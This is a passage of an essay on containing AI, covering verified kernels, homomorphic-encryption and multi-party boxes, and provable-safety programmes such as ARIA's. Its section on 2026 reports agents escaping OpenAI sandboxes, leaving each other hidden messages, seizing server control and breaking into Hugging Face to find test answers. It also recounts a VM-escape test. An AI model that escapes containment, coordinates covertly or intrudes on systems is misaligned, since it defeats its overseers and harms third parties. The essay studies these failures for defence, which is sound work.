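The requirement that devices with direct memory access behave well would be a serious one for a box that holds a large AI, because graphics processors ordinarily read and write memory directly. Their driver software would need its own proof.

seL4's developers report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the first proof in 2009. Over the same period they found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, including start-up code and code that relies on assumptions about the hardware. Versions of the kernel without proofs had defects as well, among them the one for several processor cores. So the proofs have worked where they apply, but large AI models run on hardware that is mostly outside them.

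Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now uses the same method in a commercial product. AWS says its Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart, and calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor (a hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines). According to the PLDI tutorial description *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, engineers designed the component for verification from the start and proved its isolation properties in Isabelle/HOL, the proof software that seL4's developers also use.

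### The escapes of 2026

The boxes that AI companies used in 2026 were much weaker than this. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models, working as agents that used software tools, could break into computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and could use only one network service, an internal server that supplied software packages. But that server could reach the internet, and many sandboxes shared it.

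According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began leaving one another messages on the server in May, during training, and by the end of the month they had used the server to reach the internet. In early July they overloaded it until it stopped working. Staff found that agents had gained administrator control. Staff then rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

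The next day an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent did the same. OpenAI's network controls, the outer barrier, stopped the second agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, but it then got out through the package server.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux, the operating system the sandboxes ran on, to move into OpenAI's research systems. The intrusion set off an alert that led OpenAI to connect its tests with the Hugging Face break-in.

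The agents got through using flaws in shared software, credentials that OpenAI had shared across many sandboxes, and passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online. No step in OpenAI's account relied on a flaw in a chip.

In August a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits tested the more ordinary precaution of running an agent in a virtual machine. As Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes, he asked a version of GPT-5.6 specialised for cybersecurity to break out and read a file on the host. He counted three escapes:

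| Attempt | State of the software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Missing a recent security fix | Crashed the host; the researcher expected a cleaner version to work |
| Second | All updates that his version of Linux offered | Escaped, using flaws whose fixes had not reached that version |
| Third | Virtual machine software rebuilt from the latest source | Escaped, using several flaws that nobody had reported |

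The researcher then tried Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed to expose as little as possible to attack. The agent crashed the host again but did not escape in the time he gave it, though he thought it might have with more time. Under a strict standard of containment, even the crash would count as a failure, because it affected the machine outside the box.

The set-up was easier to attack than a careful box would be. The researcher had told the agent to escape, started it outside the virtual machine and turned off the host's protections against known processor flaws. Even with those protections off, the agent found reading the host's memory through the flaws too unreliable, and succeeded through software instead. Separate layers also helped, since an access-control system on the host blocked one promising route and the virtual machine's lack of a display closed another.

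### Whether these were well-built boxes

A defender of boxing can reply that OpenAI built its box badly and watched it badly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls an escape through a flaw in internally hosted software "a classic containment failure". OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another alert, on 27 June, which staff traced to the agents before deciding that the test could continue. Green (2026) adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt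 the box after the July crash without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks.

The layers were not independent either. The sandbox was meant to contain the agents' code and the network rules their traffic, but both left the package server within reach. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It has since removed the package server from that environment and requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

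The reply explains why this box failed, but it also shows how hard a good one is to build and run. OpenAI had money, security staff and a recent breach to learn from, but its rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta found their models had broken into real systems during testing. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

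Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, helped to investigate the July incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because in six months agents will be much more capable and, if their motives don't change, will look even harder for holes. Her argument is strong against boxes made of large, frequently changing software, which will always have some undiscovered flaws. It is weaker against boxes that use physical separation or a small verified kernel, but OpenAI's sandboxes and the virtual machines in the August tests had neither. Still, OpenAI connected its agents to the package server because they needed software from it for their work, and others who want useful work from an agent will often have a similar reason to connect it to something outside its box.

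## Running the AI under encryption to reduce trust in the hardware

A sandboxed program still determines which numbers the processor adds and which memory cells it reads, so a hostile program can choose operations that trigger a hardware flaw. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano proposed removing that control by running the AI in encrypted form on a computer that doesn't have the key, so that the computer processes only numbers that look random. He worried about the heat and radiation that every computation gives off, because he thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them.

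### Computing on a bit without reading it

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it.

A one-bit version needs only exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. To hide a bit m, its owner tosses a coin to get a key bit k and hands over the masked bit c = m ⊕ k. Whatever m is, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing. Applying ⊕ with k again restores m. Here the owner wants to know whether two hidden bits differ:

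```
                   hidden bit m    key k    masked bit c
first bit               1            1           0
second bit              0            1           1
combined with ⊕         1            0           1
```

The computer has only the right-hand column, and computes 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The owner combines the two keys to get 0, and uses this to unmask the answer, 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. This is correct because the hidden bits differ, and the computer never had access to either of them.

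This method fails for AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. AND is the same as multiplying the bits, so applying it to the encrypted bits gives (m₁ ⊕ k₁)(m₂ ⊕ k₂). This product contains the mixed terms m₁k₂ and m₂k₁, which the owner can't remove using the keys alone. A fully homomorphic scheme handles both XOR and AND, as many times as the program needs. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009.

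According to Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), HomomorphicEncryption.org has standardised schemes that rely on a problem called Learning With Errors. A toy version keeps only the last two digits of each result and uses 7 as the secret number. To encrypt a 1, the owner picks a random number, say 23, and multiplies it by 7 to get 161, which becomes 61. The owner then adds a small error, say 2, and adds 50 because the bit is 1. The total, 113, becomes 13, and the encrypted bit is the pair (23, 13). To decrypt it, the owner multiplies 23 by 7 to get 61 again, subtracts that from 13, and adds 100 because the result is negative. This gives 52, which is closer to 50 than to 0 or 100, so the bit is 1.

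Anyone can XOR two such bits by adding their pairs. If (40, 29) is another encrypted 1, with an error of −1, the sum is (63, 42). Since 63 × 7 is 441, which reduces to 41, the owner gets 42 − 41 = 1. This is close to 0, so the result decrypts to 0, which matches 1 ⊕ 1.

An attacker could find the 7 by trying every possibility, but real schemes use hundreds of secret numbers. The attacker then has to solve a large set of equations that are all slightly wrong. According to *TAPAS* (2025), no known algorithm, ordinary or quantum, solves this problem efficiently under suitable conditions.

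The errors add up as the computation continues, and multiplication makes them grow much faster. In the toy version, a total above 25 makes the owner read the wrong bit. Gentry's remedy was to refresh the encrypted data from time to time by running the decryption procedure under encryption, which takes a lot of extra computation.

### From two operations to a whole AI

A reader objected that such schemes only do algebra on encrypted data, and that running an encrypted program is much harder. Christiano replied that computers are built from simple logic gates such as AND and OR, and that homomorphic encryption provides these gates. Another reader asked how a computer could carry out instructions without knowing what they are. It can do so by running a public interpreter that takes the AI's code as part of its encrypted input.

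A program often has to choose between two steps depending on a hidden bit t. The computer can't read t, so it calculates both results, a and b, and selects one with the formula b ⊕ (t AND (a ⊕ b)), which gives a if t is 1 and b if t is 0. It can read a hidden memory location in the same way, by going through every location and selecting one. Loops run for a fixed number of rounds. The computer therefore performs the same operations on the same memory cells in the same order, whatever the encrypted program is.

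Christiano's proposal then works as follows, with Hal as the untrusted AI:

1. The keepers create a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and isolate the secret key on a separate machine.
2. They encrypt Hal, along with all the data it will need.
3. A large computer runs Hal for a fixed time, using only the public key. Hal can write an answer, which stays encrypted.
4. The keepers destroy Hal.
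5. The computer runs the arbiter on the answer, also under encryption. The result is one encrypted bit, meaning "approved" or "not approved".
6. The keepers decrypt that bit, and stop if the answer has failed.
7. If it has passed, they decrypt the answer. If the answer is itself an AI, they run it under encryption and decrypt only its output.

### Why a flawed computer can still hold the AI

Christiano's security argument is that if Hal could detectably affect its surroundings, watching the computer would be a way to break the encryption. With some probabilities filled in, it goes like this:

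```
1.  Suppose running encrypted Hal causes some visible effect, such as a
    crash or a radio signal, with probability p.
2.  Suppose an encrypted harmless program of the same length causes
    it with probability q.
3.  Give someone without the secret key one of the two, chosen by coin toss.
4.  This person runs it and guesses "Hal" if the effect appears.
5.  The guess is right with probability  1/2 + (p − q)/2.
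6.  If the encryption is secure, no feasible method does noticeably better
    than 1/2, so p can't be noticeably larger than q.
```

No step requires the computer running the encrypted program to work properly. One reader mentioned processor flaws such as Spectre and suggested that Hal might send Morse code by alternating long and short computations. Christiano replied that the analogy fails because the security proof already treats this computer as an adversary, so the proof holds however flawed the computer is. Hal can't signal by pausing either, because the computer carries out the same steps whatever Hal does.

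An encrypted program can't deliberately trigger the error on the imaginary chip that adds one pair of numbers wrongly, because the program no longer chooses the numbers the chip adds. If the bad pair came up by chance, the error would corrupt Hal's calculation rather than let Hal out. Some memory flaws are triggered only when a program accesses certain cells in a certain pattern, but under encryption the pattern is the same for every program.

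Testing is also more useful than for an ordinary box, because encrypted programs of the same length put the machine through the same steps. The keepers can first run a harmless program of that length. If the machine doesn't overheat or crash during that run, it is very unlikely to do so because of Hal.

A commenter suggested that Hal could encrypt random messages with the public key until it found one whose encrypted form looked like a useful signal. Christiano answered that encryption mixes in fresh random numbers, which the keepers hide from Hal, so Hal can't predict what its data will look like outside the box. The box reveals the program's length and running time, though the keepers can hide the length with padding.

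### What the keepers still have to trust

The machine that holds the secret key must not leak it. Christiano warned that a powerful AI might recover the key from radiation given off by computations that use it. He suggested doing those computations on a quantum computer, or destroying the key and leaving a limited one that can decrypt only an approved answer. He thought a limited key was probably impossible on ordinary computers, and he had no finished design for one. The key machine still does much less than the computer that runs Hal, because it handles Hal's code only as data to encrypt and never runs Hal unencrypted.

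The keepers also need the computer to run the arbiter correctly. In the one-bit example, anyone who flips the masked bit also flips the hidden one. A faulty or hostile computer could likewise turn an encrypted "not approved" into "approved" without reading either. Hal can't direct this, but an outsider might do it deliberately, or a random error might cause it. The keepers could run the check on several different machines and compare the results.

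Christiano thought the weak point of his scheme was the test for friendliness, not the quarantine. Whether an arbiter could recognise a safe AI is a separate question, but he expected simple arbiters to be useful much sooner. For example, the keepers could ask Hal for a short program that predicts some physical measurements. The arbiter would check the program's length and predictions, then report whether the program passed. Hal is gone by the time the arbiter runs, leaving only a string of a fixed length, so the keepers can try to prove that no such string makes the arbiter misbehave.

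Even one bit gives Hal some influence. A reader suggested that it might deliberately fail to get the keepers to try a similar AI with more resources. The keepers might also decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano doubted that a quarantine would last long if the AI was doing productive work for society, and thought people would almost certainly let it out even if it said nothing.

### The hardness assumption and the attack on HAWK

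The whole security argument depends on the encryption being hard to break. Proving this for a fully homomorphic scheme of this kind would also prove that P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The encryption could therefore be breakable even if every machine works perfectly.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US government standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew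 the scheme.

The standardised homomorphic schemes rely on Learning With Errors, or structured versions of it, being hard to solve. HAWK relies instead on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) into another. Learning With Errors is also a lattice problem, but the attack on HAWK uses a symmetry in HAWK's particular lattice, and Anthropic says it doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general. The attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to break.

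The result is a reason to be cautious about the encrypted box, but it doesn't show that the box is broken. According to Green, the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He also argues that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key encryption, particularly lattice problems, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

Olejnik's *AI grinding* describes using AI to examine a homomorphic encryption scheme that a cryptography journal published in August 2026. For many of the errors the scheme allowed, its way of encoding numbers cancelled the error, and in the usual case anyone could then calculate the secret key from the public one. The designers were wrong in their argument that the scheme was as hard to break as a form of Learning With Errors. So the keepers have to trust both the hard problem and the proof that their scheme's security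 depends on it.

Researchers have also claimed attacks on the underlying lattice problems. According to *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, a quantum algorithm that Yilei Chen posted in April 2024 would have broken essentially all lattice-based fully homomorphic schemes. Chen withdrew the claim within days. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) covers a claim that Simon, a well-known researcher in quantum algorithms, made in August 2026. By 15 August, three other researchers had proved that his algorithm could not work. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but the three researchers have not withdrawn their proof.

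Finding a fast attack on Learning With Errors would not automatically free Hal. The keepers would lose their proof, but the computer would still carry out the same fixed steps, and Hal would still not know the random numbers that disguise its data. The danger would be greater if other people got the encrypted files, since they could decrypt Hal and run it without a box.

### What encryption costs

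In 2010 Christiano guessed that one ordinary processor operation would need about 300 homomorphic ones, and that even with dedicated hardware a program would run a couple of billion times slower. He thought capable people working on the problem might reduce the slowdown to a factor of 100. A later estimate on LessWrong put the slowdown of fully homomorphic encryption at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. Even at the lower figure, a three-month training run would take 250 years on the same hardware. The slowdown can be larger for single operations. By the same estimate, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds without encryption.

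Encryption slows the program partly because it has to hide which parts of memory the program uses. A commenter pointed out that going through all 500 megabytes of a program's memory for every instruction could by itself make the program about 500 million times slower. The same commenter noted that a simulated neural network would avoid most of this slowdown. If the connections between its artificial neurons are public, there is no need to hide which numbers are combined at each step, only the numbers themselves. This helps with today's large AI models, which are neural networks, but they still need an enormous number of encrypted multiplications.

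Christiano later commented that he thinks the cryptography in his post is fine, but that he no longer endorses the proposal or considers it interesting.

### Secrecy without a hardness assumption

The masked bit in the one-bit example has perfect secrecy, so even unlimited computing power can't recover the hidden bit from it. At the end of 2023, a LessWrong writer set out to build a box with the same secrecy for a whole AI. The plan used a scheme for quantum computers from Liang (2013), *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security*. In Liang's scheme, the steps of the computation depend on the secret key, which is a serious drawback because the box is meant to keep the key away from the computer running the AI.

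The writer then found that the scheme leaks and explained how in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic…*. One basic quantum operation flips a target bit if a control bit is 1 and does nothing if the control bit is 0. In this scheme, when the operation leaves the hidden data unchanged, it also leaves the encrypted data unchanged. Anyone watching can therefore read the control bit by checking whether the encrypted data changed.

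Theorems published before the plan showed that a single machine can't do this efficiently. *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2014) proved that a perfectly secret, deterministic and fully homomorphic scheme needs exponentially more resources, even with quantum computers. *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (Newman, 2018) extended such limits.

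For ordinary computers, the reason is fairly simple. If an encrypted input carries no information about what it hides, then for every possible input, some key would decrypt the ciphertext to that input. The computer's reply has to be right for all of those keys, so it must contain the answer for every possible input. With n-bit inputs and yes-or-no answers, a scheme that can handle any function would need replies of 2^n bits.

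The same writer's next attempt used several machines. In the one-bit example, the owner could send the key to one machine and the masked bit to another. Neither machine would have any information about the hidden bit, and both could apply ⊕ to what they held. The writer used a program to search for other two-bit operations that the machines could do this way without communicating, and it found only those that can be built from ⊕.

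With three machines that can communicate, any program becomes possible. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, which the writer posted on 19 July 2026, uses secure multi-party computation, a technique that two groups of cryptographers discovered independently in the 1980s. The owner hides a secret as the height of a random straight line at x = 0, and gives the machines its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. One height is compatible with every possible secret, while two are enough to work out the line. In this example the arithmetic wraps around at 7, so that 7 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 1:

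```
                                    machine 1   machine 2   machine 3
secret 3, on the line 3 + 2x            5           0           2
secret 2, on the line 2 + 4x            6           3           0
each machine adds its numbers           4           3           2
each machine multiplies its numbers     2           0           0
```

The sums lie on the line 5 + 6x, which equals 5, the sum of the secrets, at x = 0. The products lie on the curve 6 + 2x + x², which equals 6, their product, at x = 0. It takes three points to determine such a curve, and multiplying again would produce one that needs more points than there are machines. So after each multiplication, the machines generate a random number that none of them knows, add it to the hidden product and reveal only the total. They then subtract fresh shares of the random number from the total, which leaves shares of the product that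 lie on a straight line.

Christiano's security argument now works without assuming that some computational problem is hard. If Hal's code could make one of the machines blow up, the explosion would reveal something about the code, which is impossible because that machine has no information about it. According to the post, the Game of Life, a small simulated world, took about one second per step, three times as long as without the protection.

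The factor of three comes from a toy program that kept all three machines' shares on one computer. A real box would have to keep the machines apart, because data leaking between any two of them could reveal Hal's code. The writer recommends at least one kilometre, since researchers have confirmed covert channels that reach 87.5 metres. The writer also notes that even disconnected computers inside metal cages can leak. At one kilometre, each round of multiplications that has to wait for the previous one adds at least 3.3 microseconds, so a billion rounds would add almost an hour.

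The simple version in the post also assumes that all three machines follow the protocol, whereas Christiano's secrecy argument holds however the computer misbehaves. The original 1980s protocol has extra steps to handle machines that break the rules. The owner must also trust the machine that splits up Hal's code and assembles the answer, much as Christiano's keepers must trust the machine that holds their key.

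## The case for an AI whose safety is proved

A box protects people only while they keep the AI inside it, and Christiano doubted they would keep it there for long if it was doing productive work. An AI that would do no harm outside a box avoids this problem. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued for building one in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which they wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

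They wanted an AI that prefers to be good and to stay good, rather than one with "an extra conscience module" that holds it back from what it would prefer to do. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people killed. An AI with good goals should likewise refuse to change them, if it can correctly predict the effects of changing its own program.

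Proofs could help establish what an AI is trying to do. Nobody could have proved in advance that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, but someone inspecting its program might have found that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees of this kind. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try again. A mistaken change to its goals is worse, because the changed AI may have no reason to undo it.

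### A million rewrites

An AI that improves itself may have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave no odds for each change. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is then:

```
(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000  ≈  1/e  ≈  0.37
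```

So there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one change goes wrong, even though each was very safe. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance that each rewrite fails | No failure in 50 rewrites | No failure in a million rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.995% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999995% | 99.9% |

If an AI reaches its final form in 50 large steps, people may be able to examine each one, and a one-in-a-million risk per step would be excellent. But testing alone is unlikely to show that the risk is that small. Adding up the risks of each rewrite also overstates the total risk if the rewrites share their risks, because the same hidden flaw may then ruin many of them or none. It overstates the total, too, if someone can notice a bad rewrite and reverse it.

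### Why a long proof can be as reliable as a short one

Yudkowsky took his answer to the sum from chip design. A mid-2000s processor could have 155 million transistors, and its maker could not repair it after sale, as Intel had found with the Pentium. In a 2005 comment, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could by itself prove a processor's design correct "in the age of the universe". Engineers proved designs correct by choosing the intermediate results, called lemmas, and having a computer verify the proof.

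He thought the most important property of such a proof was that length does not make it less reliable. If the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps add "no independent sources of failure".

Proofs that people check by eye become less reliable as they get longer. If a mathematician makes an unnoticed mistake in one step out of every thousand, a ten-step proof will be free of mistakes 99 per cent of the time, but a proof of ten thousand steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. Mistakes in published proofs seem to be common. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes about them, includes a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of a journal that reviewed mathematical papers. He thought most of the new results were true, but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong.

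A computer can check every step of a proof against the same fixed rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of that theorem, which the company's AI model Claude had written in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude's proof has 13 million lines, so a person reading one line per second would need 150 days of nonstop reading to finish it.

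An AI that rewrites itself could use proofs in the same way, accepting a change only if it comes with a proof that the new program keeps the old goals. The million separate risks in the sum would then become a few shared ones, such as an inconsistent logical system, a bug in the checking program or an error in the statement of the goals. If the total chance of such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the whole chain of rewrites has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the intended goals, however long it is. Yudkowsky didn't have a method for doing this, and in his later work with Herreshoff, Löb's theorem obstructed the most direct approach.

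### What MIRI did and did not claim

Muehlhauser wrote his article partly because people kept accusing Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI. He began with encryption, where the phrase "provably secure" had already misled people. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Rabin's theorem was correct, but his security requirements did not cover this attack.

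The proof itself may also be wrong. In 2007 cryptographers published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page security proof. The proof contained a mistake that nobody noticed, and two years later other researchers showed that the signature was easy to break.

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can be certain an AI is safe, because the specification may leave out something people care about and the reasoning may contain an error. He expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy. MIRI's message was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and that without such a proof it definitely won't. The article gives good reasons for the first claim but hardly any for the second.

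Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would give people more confidence in it, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. A reader later sent him passages from 2008 in which Yudkowsky wrote about a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that designers might build only its top layer of control in a way that allows proofs.

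### Assuming that a provably safe AI exists

People who discuss boxing sometimes assume, for the sake of argument, that a provably safe AI exists, meaning a program with a valid proof of safety covering every input. Greater intelligence won't help this AI break its specification, because it doesn't do so on any input. Nobody needs a box to enforce the specification, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

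The assumption doesn't imply that anyone has the program. Given a fixed specification, a computer could in principle try every possible program and proof until it found a matching pair, but the search might outlast the universe. The assumption also gives no reason to trust an AI that lacks such a proof, and it doesn't prevent somebody else from running an unsafe one.

The proof also doesn't establish anything about the hardware. Yudkowsky and colleagues addressed this by describing a computer chip as an "almost perfectly deterministic" environment. But if a random hardware error has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining each rewrite, the chance of getting through a million rewrites is again 37 per cent, even if every proof is valid.

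The AI could have two machines prepare each rewrite and continue only if the results match. Even if any two errors would match, both machines would have to fail on the same rewrite. The chance of that is 1 in 10^12 per rewrite, or one in a million over a million rewrites. But this works only if the machines fail independently, and two Pentiums with the same division flaw would have given the same wrong answer. Another approach is to extend the proof to the hardware.

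### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about an AI's internal structure still leaves open what its actions will do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework for guarantees about these effects. It has three parts, and one of their examples is a system that screens orders for DNA and other biological molecules:

| Part | What it does | In the screening example |
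|---|---|---|
| **World model** | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world | Relates the structure of a molecule to disease |
| **Safety specification** | States which effects are acceptable | Requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals |
| **Verifier** | Provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check | Shows that the risk from an approved sequence is below a set limit |

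Without a world model, a proof can cover only what the AI outputs for a given input. It could show, for example, that a chatbot never prints certain words, but not that its advice never hurts anyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer such guarantees to testing because testers can miss serious failures and an AI may behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They draw a more hopeful comparison with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent.

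The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step and a proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should expect the AI to meet the specification in the real world with probability (1 − ε)^n. The calculation is the same as for the rewrites. With one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the guarantee falls to 37 per cent after about eleven and a half days. The true chance of safety may be higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm. People can also approve the AI for a short period and verify it again before the next one.

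Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof needs a model that covers everything the AI might do. People must also understand the model well enough to trust it, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge may conflict with accuracy.

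The framework does not specify how people build the AI or whether they box it. In the framework's basic form, the verifier must approve each output before it can affect the world. The AI producing the outputs can then be untrusted, much like Hal behind Christiano's arbiter, and the guarantee applies to the whole system. If the AI shares a computer with the verifier, the hardware must also stop the AI from interfering with the verifier.

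### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), he warned that formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible". He proposed using such an AI to help write specifications for ambitious tasks, and then find solutions that people could certify.

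ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024. It planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let advanced AI do useful work, such as managing energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple as director. Her revised plan of that month, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

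Another reason, according to ARIA's web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, is that developers had made high-risk AI openly available, contrary to one of the plan's hypotheses. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that other people run without one.

The programme now concentrates its applications on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, asks teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying its software, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and a proof's assumptions may fail in use. It has funded eight projects, whose aims include containing AI agents, so a programme that set out to guarantee what AI does now also supports work on boxing it.

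In August 2026 ARIA moved *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the research area that had included the programme, into another area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The move did not affect active funding or narrow the area's remit, so the change of direction had come earlier.

The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA is still building and testing the main toolkit, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

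### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Dalrymple's prediction about general AI models held up well for proofs about software. According to ARIA's call for proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company.

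The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix them before it could complete a proof.

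*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that works out at about 750,000 lines for each test program. Nobody has to read these lines or trust Claude, because a separate program checks them. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people can inspect it carefully.

Like the proofs for some versions of seL4, these cover the compiled code. But they hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, not for a physical chip. The properties are also limited, since a library that always gave wrong answers would still satisfy them if it never crashed.

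### Proofs about an AI

Claude wrote the proofs about the 123 libraries, but they establish nothing about Claude. Verifying the software that runs Claude would not establish anything about it either. A language model is a neural network, and the software that runs it mostly multiplies and adds billions of numbers, called parameters, which training has set. A proof could show that the software does this arithmetic correctly, but the model's behaviour would still depend on the parameters, which no programmer wrote to meet a specification.

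Researchers can prove things about a network's behaviour by working out limits on its outputs. Suppose a very small network controls a heater. It takes two readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and anything above 1.1 is a dangerous amount of power:

```
first neuron    =  max(0, a − b)
second neuron   =  max(0, a + b − 1)
heater power    =  first neuron + second neuron
```

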